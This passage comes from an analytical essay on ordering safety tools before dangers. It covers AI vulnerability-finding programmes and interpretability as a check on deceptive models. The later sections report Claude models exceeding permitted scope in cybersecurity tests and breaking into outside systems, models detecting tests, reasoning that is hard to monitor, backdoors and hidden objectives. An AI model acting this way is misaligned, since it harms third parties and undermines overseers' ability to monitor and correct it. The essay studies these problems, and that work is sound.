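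Bostrom's own example, nanotechnology, concerns deployment as well as the order of invention. He wanted defences to be in place before offensive capabilities became available to many independent powers. Under this rule, one laboratory could develop an offensive capability first, as long as defences were deployed, not just invented, before many powers had it.

### Telling protection from danger

Nielsen mainly objects that it's often hard to know which technologies will prove protective. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles, for example, may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom's 2002 list also included superintelligence, partly because it could speed up defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence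 as protective.

Nielsen has only a partial reply to this objection. Some existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are easy to classify. For the rest, he recommends regular re-evaluation by independent judges with different backgrounds, more historical surveys of technologies that had surprising consequences, and perhaps prediction markets. These measures help most when people can still change course, because a funder can stop paying for a project that turns out to be dangerous but can't withdraw a published discovery.

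The objection is weaker for narrower questions. Forecasters may not be able to say whether surveillance is protective overall, but they can often say whether a particular tool limits a particular danger, and what the tool and the danger each depend on.

### Five ways to connect a tool and a danger

If all the links are strict prerequisites, a safety tool and a dangerous capability can stand in one of five relations:

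| Relation | Example | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The danger needs the tool | A nuclear reactor needs a way to control its chain reaction | The tool |
| The tool needs the dangerous capability | A vaccine against an engineered virus needs the virus's genetic sequence | The danger |
| Both branch from a shared prerequisite | Methods for growing viruses lead to vaccines and to biological weapons | Open |
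| One capability serves both | Finding a software flaw helps people repair it or attack through it | Neither, since they arrive together |
| No link | Protective masks and engineered viruses | Open |

When a danger depends on a tool, the tool arrives first, which is favourable, but work on the tool also brings the danger closer. *Safety regulators* (2020) uses the example of nuclear power and describes control of the chain reaction as the step that "unlocked" its use. This order is guaranteed only for dangers that depend on the tool. Unlike a reactor, the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima did not need a controlled chain reaction.

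When a defensive tool requires the dangerous capability, nobody can build the tool before that capability exists. The most people can do is limit who has the capability and shorten the time until the tool is ready.

Many safety measures come late even though nothing prevented them from coming earlier. A reader of *Safety regulators* pointed out that people usually develop safety measures in response to harm they have experienced. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet aircraft. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Learning this way works much less well for a danger that could do irreversible damage the first time.

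If attack and defence need the same capability, faster research helps both. Bostrom called such advances "neutral from a security perspective", unless a responsible country makes them. The simplest case for a funder is when the defensive tool and the dangerous capability are not linked, because extra work on the tool then makes it more likely to arrive first without speeding up the danger.

### The odds in a branch

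Counting the possible sequences in a branch, as in the earlier five-item example, leaves out how quickly people complete each step. A better model gives each step a random waiting time.

Suppose the shared prerequisite has just arrived, and the tool needs two more steps, one after the other, while the danger needs one. Suppose also that each step has the same chance of being finished in any month, however long people have worked on it. The next step to be finished is then equally likely to be the tool's or the danger's. The tool comes first only if the next two steps to be finished are both its own, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

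Now suppose extra funding triples the rate at which people complete the tool's steps. The next step finished is the tool's with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4, and the tool comes first with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. In general, if the tool needs k steps at rate s and the danger needs one step at rate d, the tool comes first with probability

(s / (s + d))^k

| Change | Chance that the tool comes first |
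|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Tool's rate doubled | 44% |
| Tool's rate tripled | 56% |
| Tool's rate multiplied by ten | 83% |
| One of the tool's two steps already complete | 50% |

Slowing the danger to a third of its rate has the same effect as tripling the tool's rate, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. Completing one of the tool's steps in advance helps nearly as much.

These figures are too optimistic because they leave out spillovers between fields, like those in the growth model of Pichler and colleagues. If tripling the tool's rate also raised the danger's rate by half, the tool's chance of arriving first would be 44% instead of 56%.

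The assumption of a constant monthly chance matters too. If every step took exactly a year, the danger would always come first, but tripling the tool's rate would make the tool always come first. A change in speed is more decisive when the waits are more predictable.

### When everything speeds up

Speeding up both sides equally leaves the odds at 1/4, since the ratio of the rates is the same, but it shortens the gap between the two arrivals. If each step takes a year on average and the danger comes first, the tool follows about 20 months later on average. At double speed, the gap is about 10 months. The shorter gap helps only if the harm depends on calendar time. If attackers also get twice as much done each month, they may do just as much damage in the shorter time.

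The odds change if some steps take a fixed time. Suppose the tool protects nobody until six months after its second step, because people need that long to install it. Both steps must now come before the danger, and the danger must also not arrive during the six months that follow. At a rate of one arrival a year, the chance of no arrival in six months is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so the overall chance that the tool is ready in time is 0.25 × 0.61, or about 15%.

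If research on both sides then doubles in speed but installation still takes six months, the tool's chance falls to about 9%. At ten times the original speed, it is about 1 in 600. Speeding up research on both sides therefore favours the side with shorter fixed delays. Building hardware can delay either side in this way, but software also has fixed delays, and most of them affect defenders.

### Where attackers and defenders part

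A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something the program should prevent, such as reading another person's files. Attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw, so an AI system that becomes good at finding flaws becomes useful to both at once.

After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a working attack. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the repair. If we treat confirming, repairing and installing as three steps against the attacker's one, and assume all the steps have equal rates, the formula gives defenders a 1 in 8 chance of finishing first.

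In practice, though, defenders may learn of a flaw months before any attacker does, or the flaw may not interest attackers. The formula is still a useful warning that better discovery alone tends to help the side with fewer steps left.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of automated defence so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching widely used open-source programs, without human help, for flaws that the organisers had planted.

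DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final, and DARPA (2024) gives the counts for the semifinal.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 repairs for real flaws. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair and spent about $152 per task.

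The figures are totals for all seven teams, so no single system did this well. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK* and found that reliability explained most of the differences in score. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, whose system did well early but added little after the third of seven phases. The low scores of some other teams may also reflect crashes more than a lack of skill.

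Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the 63 planted flaws were to find and repair. One standard testing method found 34, and a simple AI repair program, given proof of each flaw, correctly repaired 31. So ordinary methods could find or repair about half the flaws, and for these methods repair was about as hard as discovery.

On this evidence, automated repair was not far behind automated discovery by 2025. The competition's scoring encouraged that result, since a repair earned three to six points and proof of a flaw earned only one or two. The organisers checked the repairs against proofs of the flaws from all the teams, but the competition left out much of the work that follows in practice, since no maintainer had to review the repairs alongside other work and no user had to install them.

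Repairs may also be less reliable outside a competition. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study in which about half of AI-generated security repairs failed.

### More flaws than people can repair

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave large technology companies and other organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

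A month later, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Anthropic concluded that progress was now limited by how fast flaws could be verified, disclosed and repaired, rather than how fast they could be found.

The speed of repairs depended on who owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using a public Anthropic model on their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, maintainers had repaired only 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but this early figure probably leaves out most of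 the slow cases.

By November the numbers were much larger. Anthropic (2026) publishes these counts for open-source software, covering flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
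| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share will probably rise, because many of the reports are recent. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without outside review, so the stages are not a simple sequence.

Critics put the number of repairs lower still. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, up from 202 in September. This count comes from a separate public ledger, which seems to miss many repairs. VulnCheck itself noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The dashboard total then rose by 208 in two months, so repairs have not stalled, despite the ledger's small increase. However, outsiders can't yet check most of Anthropic's figures, because the details stay secret while users are still at risk. In June, security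 expert Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the refusal to release details a big problem.

### The cost of checking

Unchecked reports can use up the time maintainers need for repairs. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but unreviewed findings can be much less reliable. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By early November, Stenberg had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were of low severity.

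One remedy is to have someone other than the maintainers check the AI findings. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of the danger. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of known flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. It may be that most of the flaws were never useful to attackers, that early repair is working, or that attackers haven't got round to them yet. Each explanation is probably true of some flaws, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

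### From repair to installation

A patch protects only those who install it. According to a Moody's report described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026), organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, and 107 days to patch other flaws. The data are from February 2026, before Project Glasswing, so the delay may have changed.

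Estimates of how soon attackers exploit disclosed flaws vary widely. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that figure from the security company Rapid7. But Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, analysed 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. Only about 23% were in the catalogue within a week of publication.

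The two methods are probably biased in opposite directions. The government catalogue began only in 2021, so a flaw that criminals used in 2017 can appear to have gone unused for four years. A study of recent attacks can make the delay look too short, because it can't yet include this year's flaws that attackers will first use in 2028. Delays in installing fixes matter on either estimate. If attacks start within days, a median delay of 87 days leaves most organisations exposed at the start. If they start after nine months, prompt installation would prevent a large share of them.

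Faster AI repair can only partly solve this. As a rough calculation, two weeks to write a repair plus 87 days to install it is 101 days. Cutting the two weeks to 45 minutes, the average in DARPA's final, would reduce the total by only 14%. Halving the installation time would reduce it by 43%.

Repairs can also be written but not installed. A project may fix a flaw in the main copy of its code but not in the version that people use, a problem Bressers (2026) discusses in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*.

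Some of the waiting is customary. Researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair is available, so that users have time to update. This protects users only if attackers don't discover the flaw in the meantime. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents weaken this protection because they can work from clues that become public before users have updated. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which also suggests that several people often find the same flaw, though some duplicates may be repeat findings by Anthropic's own models.

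A waiting period set by custom can change as soon as people agree to change it, unlike the time it takes to build a factory. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates because AI is finding so many flaws, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

### What early access buys

Early access is meant to give defenders a head start when the capability they need cannot be invented before the one attackers need. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because, in its view, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

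Defenders keep their head start only until attackers can get a similar model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from an earlier estimate of six to ten. If the newer figure applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. By the end of that period, open-source maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and most of the possible flaws were still waiting for review.

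The real head start may have been shorter. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can find large numbers of them, but says its model is ahead on the most sophisticated ones. If Schneier is right, withholding Mythos Preview kept little from attackers, and the main benefit of Glasswing was to make defenders start looking for flaws.

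Limited access still seems to have restrained attackers somewhat. The Moody's report found that AI agents can already compromise systems within days, but that high computing costs and restricted access limit their use in large campaigns. Moody's expects those barriers to be temporary.

For software flaws, access and deployment matter more than the order of invention. The capability to find flaws arrives for attackers and defenders at the same time, and by 2025 automated repair was close behind. Since then, the biggest differences have been in who could use these capabilities and how quickly they could act on the results. Mozilla and the volunteer maintainers both had Mythos Preview's findings, but Mozilla had staff to repair its own code and could send updates directly to its users.

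The one way the order of invention matters is in who gets the capability first. Defenders had early access only because the company that developed the model chose to share it with them. If a criminal group had developed the same model, it would have had the head start instead. A prerequisite network can't represent this because it shows what a capability needs, not who has it.

A network could still have helped funders set priorities. For software security, it would have shown several steps between finding a flaw and protecting a user, but only one between finding the flaw and attacking. That is a good reason to fund report checkers, maintainers' time and faster updates before funding better ways to find flaws. The network could not have shown how long each step would take, or that more than 4,000 reported flaws would still be unrepaired seven months after Glasswing began.

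## Interpretability: whether it can arrive before the systems it should check

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, using its internals (its parameters and the activity they produce) as well as its answers. A tool for inspecting AI systems is separate from the systems that most need inspecting, so it could arrive before them. By contrast, a better way of finding software flaws becomes available to attackers and defenders at the same time.

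The main reason to look inside an AI system is that it might deceive the people testing it. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing for deceit through behaviour alone to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be useful, but nobody should rely on them.

Whether interpretability comes in time depends on which of two thresholds counts as its arrival:

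- **Finding some problems.** Researchers can use a model's internals to find or explain some serious faults that someone planted or that have already shown up in its behaviour.
- **Ruling out hidden problems.** If an inspection finds nothing, people can be confident that the model has no serious fault. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for a highly reliable safeguard.

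An inspection that catches most hidden faults gives much less assurance than one that catches nearly all of them. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, and the inspection never raises a false alarm. If the inspection catches three-quarters of faults, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.7%. If it catches 99.9%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.011%. But to show with 95% confidence that a method catches 99.9% of faults, researchers would have to plant about 3,000 faults that resemble real ones and find them all.

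### Four prerequisites

The most direct path to the second threshold is a chain of four steps, each of which needs the one before.

| Step | What it provides | Does it need a capable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A model whose internal activity researchers can record and change | Yes, as the thing to study |
| Parts | A way to break that activity into meaningful pieces | Not at first, but a method that works on small models needs checking on large ones |
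| Labels | A description of what each piece does, for millions of pieces | Yes, to write the labels |
| Proof | Experiments showing that the labels predict what the model does | Yes, to study and usually to run the experiments |

Labelling needs AI because a model contains too many features for people to label by hand. Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. At five minutes per label, one person would need about 1,250 working years to label 30 million and about 42,000 to label a billion. Researchers were already using AI models to write labels by 2023.

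Access to models depends on permission as well as technology. Most published work on individual neurons uses open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether this work applies to the companies' private designs, but expects that at least some of it does.

Probes can also reach the first threshold, without the full chain. A probe is a small classifier that learns from examples to recognise something, such as a harmful request, in a model's internal activity. It needs access, but not a list of parts or labels for them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, calling them a "really boring technique" that works. Parts and labels are therefore only helpful prerequisites for finding problems that people can already give examples of. The full chain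 is closer to a strict prerequisite for finding a kind of deceit that nobody has seen, because there are no examples to train a probe on.

The dangerous capability doesn't depend on this chain. Cremer and Whittlestone put interpretability on their map as a step towards high-level machine intelligence, but developers have built every leading model so far without understanding much of what happens inside it.

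### Amodei's race

Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He thinks nobody can stop AI from advancing but people can change the order in which things arrive, which is essentially the case for differential technology development. His long-term aim is a check-up, like a brain scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

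In April 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, interpretability would be ready between 2030 and 2035, at least three years too late. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. That lead wouldn't close the gap unless the research also went faster than he expected, and in much of the essay he urges more people to work on it.

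Anthropic's own goal, which had an earlier date and a lower standard, was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A method that reliably caught 60% of problems would meet that goal but fall far short of ruling out the rest.

### Doubts about reliability

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), written shortly after Amodei's essay, he explains that he no longer does because the tools make errors, there is no known right answer to check their results against, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent. If researchers understand 99.9% of a model with a million parts, they could still have missed something in the other thousand.

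One reader replied that people could run only the 99.9% of a model they understood. Another answered that no explanation so far had accounted for more than roughly 20% to 50% of the small piece of a model it was meant to explain. Even labeling every part might not be enough, because parts that each make sense could combine into something harmful.

Nanda doesn't think the alternatives are reliable either. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability, but would probably start with simpler checks, such as having another model read the steps that an AI system writes out as it reasons. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further, arguing that anything someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it.

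Both companies' teams have since moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. In the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

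In December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar shift, saying it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This suggests that the team no longer thinks pursuing a complete account of the model is the best use of the next year. The shift is still compatible with the 2027 goal, since detecting most problems may not require one.

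Lindsey also gives a reason to doubt Nanda's first choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader of Nanda's post had already argued in 2025 that the systems people most need to control might reason in ways nobody can read. That would make checks on internals more necessary, though no more reliable.

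### The hope of automated research

Nanda makes one large exception to his pessimism. He thinks it reasonably likely that many AI systems will do thousands of years' worth of interpretability research before superintelligence, and he doesn't feel able to predict the result. They might make breakthroughs, or inspect every part of a model in detail, which people can't do. He suspects other uses of those systems, such as overseeing other AI, would deserve priority.

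Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both think that current methods can't rule out hidden faults, but that much more research might change this. They differ mainly on whether human researchers could develop good enough methods without AI doing most of the work.

The more that depends on automated researchers, the more it matters whether they are trustworthy. A deceptive system that labels another model's parts could describe a harmful part as harmless. A weaker, better understood model would be a safer labeller if it can do the job.

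### The return to neurons

Recent work on the second and third steps has changed the chain. Neurons are the network's basic units, and each produces a number as the model processes a token. Early researchers found neurons in image models that detected cars or wheels, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

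The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons mixes unrelated concepts. To separate them, researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features". These were the 30 million pieces that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers could then follow the links between features. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature leads to "Austin".

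In 2026, several groups returned to analyzing neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a computation takes no more neurons than features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was mostly a misreading. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

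According to Cammarata, many neurons that look muddled grew from one idea. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models and tests, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure three years of progress. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

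Part of the improvement seems to come from changes in the networks themselves. Cammarata retrained an old image model with newer design features introduced to help deep networks learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. Work meant to make models more capable therefore also made at least one of them easier to interpret.

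*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines what neurons do as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron that responds to questions about both the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". It seems to have two unrelated jobs only if one ignores this output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

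An automated description of what activates the same neuron doesn't mention "John", so someone who relied on that description would not have known what the neuron does.

These results also suggest that the prerequisites would have been hard to map correctly in advance. Something like the sparse autoencoder now looks like one of two routes to understanding language models, and researchers had the other available from the start. A forecaster in 2023 would reasonably have made such a tool a strict prerequisite.

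### Do the labels predict behaviour?

The fourth step is the one that separates an explanation from a plausible story. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of each one. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Recognition.** Given only the description, another model judged whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
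- **Replacement.** Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. When the researchers substituted activity predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair. This test covered only strong activity.
- **Construction.** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

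This is good evidence that the labels describe something real, but falls well short of what a safety inspection needs. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron activates on one passage in a thousand and the errors are spread evenly across passages, a label that is right 95% of the time will give about 50 false alarms for each real activation. The missing 27% in the second test is also a bigger safety problem than it looks, because a rare but dangerous behaviour could fall entirely within it.

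Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% as the limit on the increase in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
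|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. A Gemma model 100 times the size needs about 20 times as many. The work of following a model's reasoning therefore grows more slowly than the model does. Whether inspectors can keep up depends on how fast AI labour gets cheaper, and its price may well fall faster than the work grows.

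### What audits have found

The clearest test of the first threshold is a blind audit, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and others who don't know what it is try to find it. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" gave a model a hidden flaw (his example is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task) and several "blue teams" looked for it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the research paper on the exercise, reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data.

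Three out of four teams succeeding is encouraging, but four teams is a very small sample. A method that worked only a quarter of the time would do at least this well in about one in 20 such exercises. The successful teams also used other techniques, so the result doesn't measure interpretability alone. And they knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas someone inspecting a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

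*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources. It compares each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining. The differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The method works best when a trustworthy earlier version exists, because the comparison may not reveal a fault that was there before retraining.

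Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which fits the idea that the full chain is most valuable where nobody has labelled examples. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, a kind of fault that a model's answers wouldn't reveal.

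Researchers have mostly used interpretability to study real faults after they were discovered. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the exercise allowed in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute noticed this from the model's behaviour. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth was in relevant transcripts that the search missed.

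The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Lindsey says the interpretability team has put significant effort into such investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This work is useful and meets the first threshold as defined here, but an inspection before release would have been more useful.

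### METR's review

No combination of methods had reached the second threshold by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intent) was low. It based this on several claims, including that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely.

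In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

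Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. But the company had a strong incentive to present its best evidence, so the reviewers' doubts are hard to dismiss as the result of limited access.

Their reasoning also implies that the low risk won't last. If models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough harm, each improvement in their capabilities makes them less safe, and the argument gives no other reason to expect them to stay safe.

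### Which relation fits each threshold

Finding some problems and building a dangerous system both require a trained model capable enough to be worth studying. Of the five relations between a tool and a danger, this one allows either to come first. If the danger is a model that could cause a catastrophe while hiding its aims, the tool came first, because blind audits were succeeding by 2025 and METR thought in July 2026 that models still lacked the necessary capabilities.

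Ruling out hidden problems is harder to place in the order of dependencies. Researchers can develop the method on weaker models, so its development can follow a separate branch from the dangerous systems. But they can't finish checking a particular system until it exists, so what matters is whether they finish before people deploy it or give it important work. Developers have some control over this because they can wait. Internal use makes waiting harder because a company may rely on a model long before releasing it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

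The problem is worse if the method also needs AI systems to do the research that completes it, because a system able to solve interpretability might itself be the one that needs checking. The network can't settle this, because an arrow from "capable AI" to "finished method" doesn't show how capable the AI has to be. The network also doesn't show whether the second threshold can be reached at all.

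### Is there a useful interval?

Automating interpretability research depends on an interval in which models are able enough to help but not yet dangerous. Even a long interval would not be enough if models sped up interpretability and capabilities research equally. Suppose that when the interval begins, ruling out hidden faults needs another six years of research at the old pace, roughly the middle of what remains of Amodei's range, and capabilities need another three years to become dangerous. Speeding up both equally would still let capabilities become dangerous first.

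| Speed-up of interpretability | Speed-up of capabilities | Months until the method is ready | Months until the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72 | 36 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 7.2 | 9 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. As in the earlier odds calculation, if AI speeds up interpretability and capabilities equally, the dangerous capabilities still arrive first. In this example, AI has to speed up interpretability at least twice as much as capabilities for the method to be ready in time.

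AI could help interpretability arrive in time. Millions of agents can label millions of neurons at once, and a program can test each label by checking whether it predicts the neuron's activity. AI has progressed fastest on work that is easy to check in this way. But there is no simple test of whether the final step, the inspection itself, has missed something. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to use AI help on capabilities. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's researchers use their unreleased model to write software, produce training data and automate engineering.

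The interval has already begun by any reasonable standard, since AI agents now write the labels and run many of the experiments. Its end is harder to date, partly because dangerous capabilities don't all arrive together. Models can already break into real systems, so the interval is over or nearly over for hacking. The intrusions are weaker evidence about hidden aims, because the tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards and Claude had been told in four of the incidents that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Even so, partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models interfering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

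The pace of AI research suggests that interpretability may have little time left to arrive. Anthropic treats a doubling of its rate of progress by AI as a warning sign for automated research, and its August report said this had not yet happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't examine much of this evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

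The current AI 2027 forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that is right, the best possible assistant for interpretability research will arrive within about a year, but it may also be the first system that current methods can't adequately check. Any interpretability work that weaker models can finish before then is worth more than the same work done afterwards, because people will have less reason to distrust the result.

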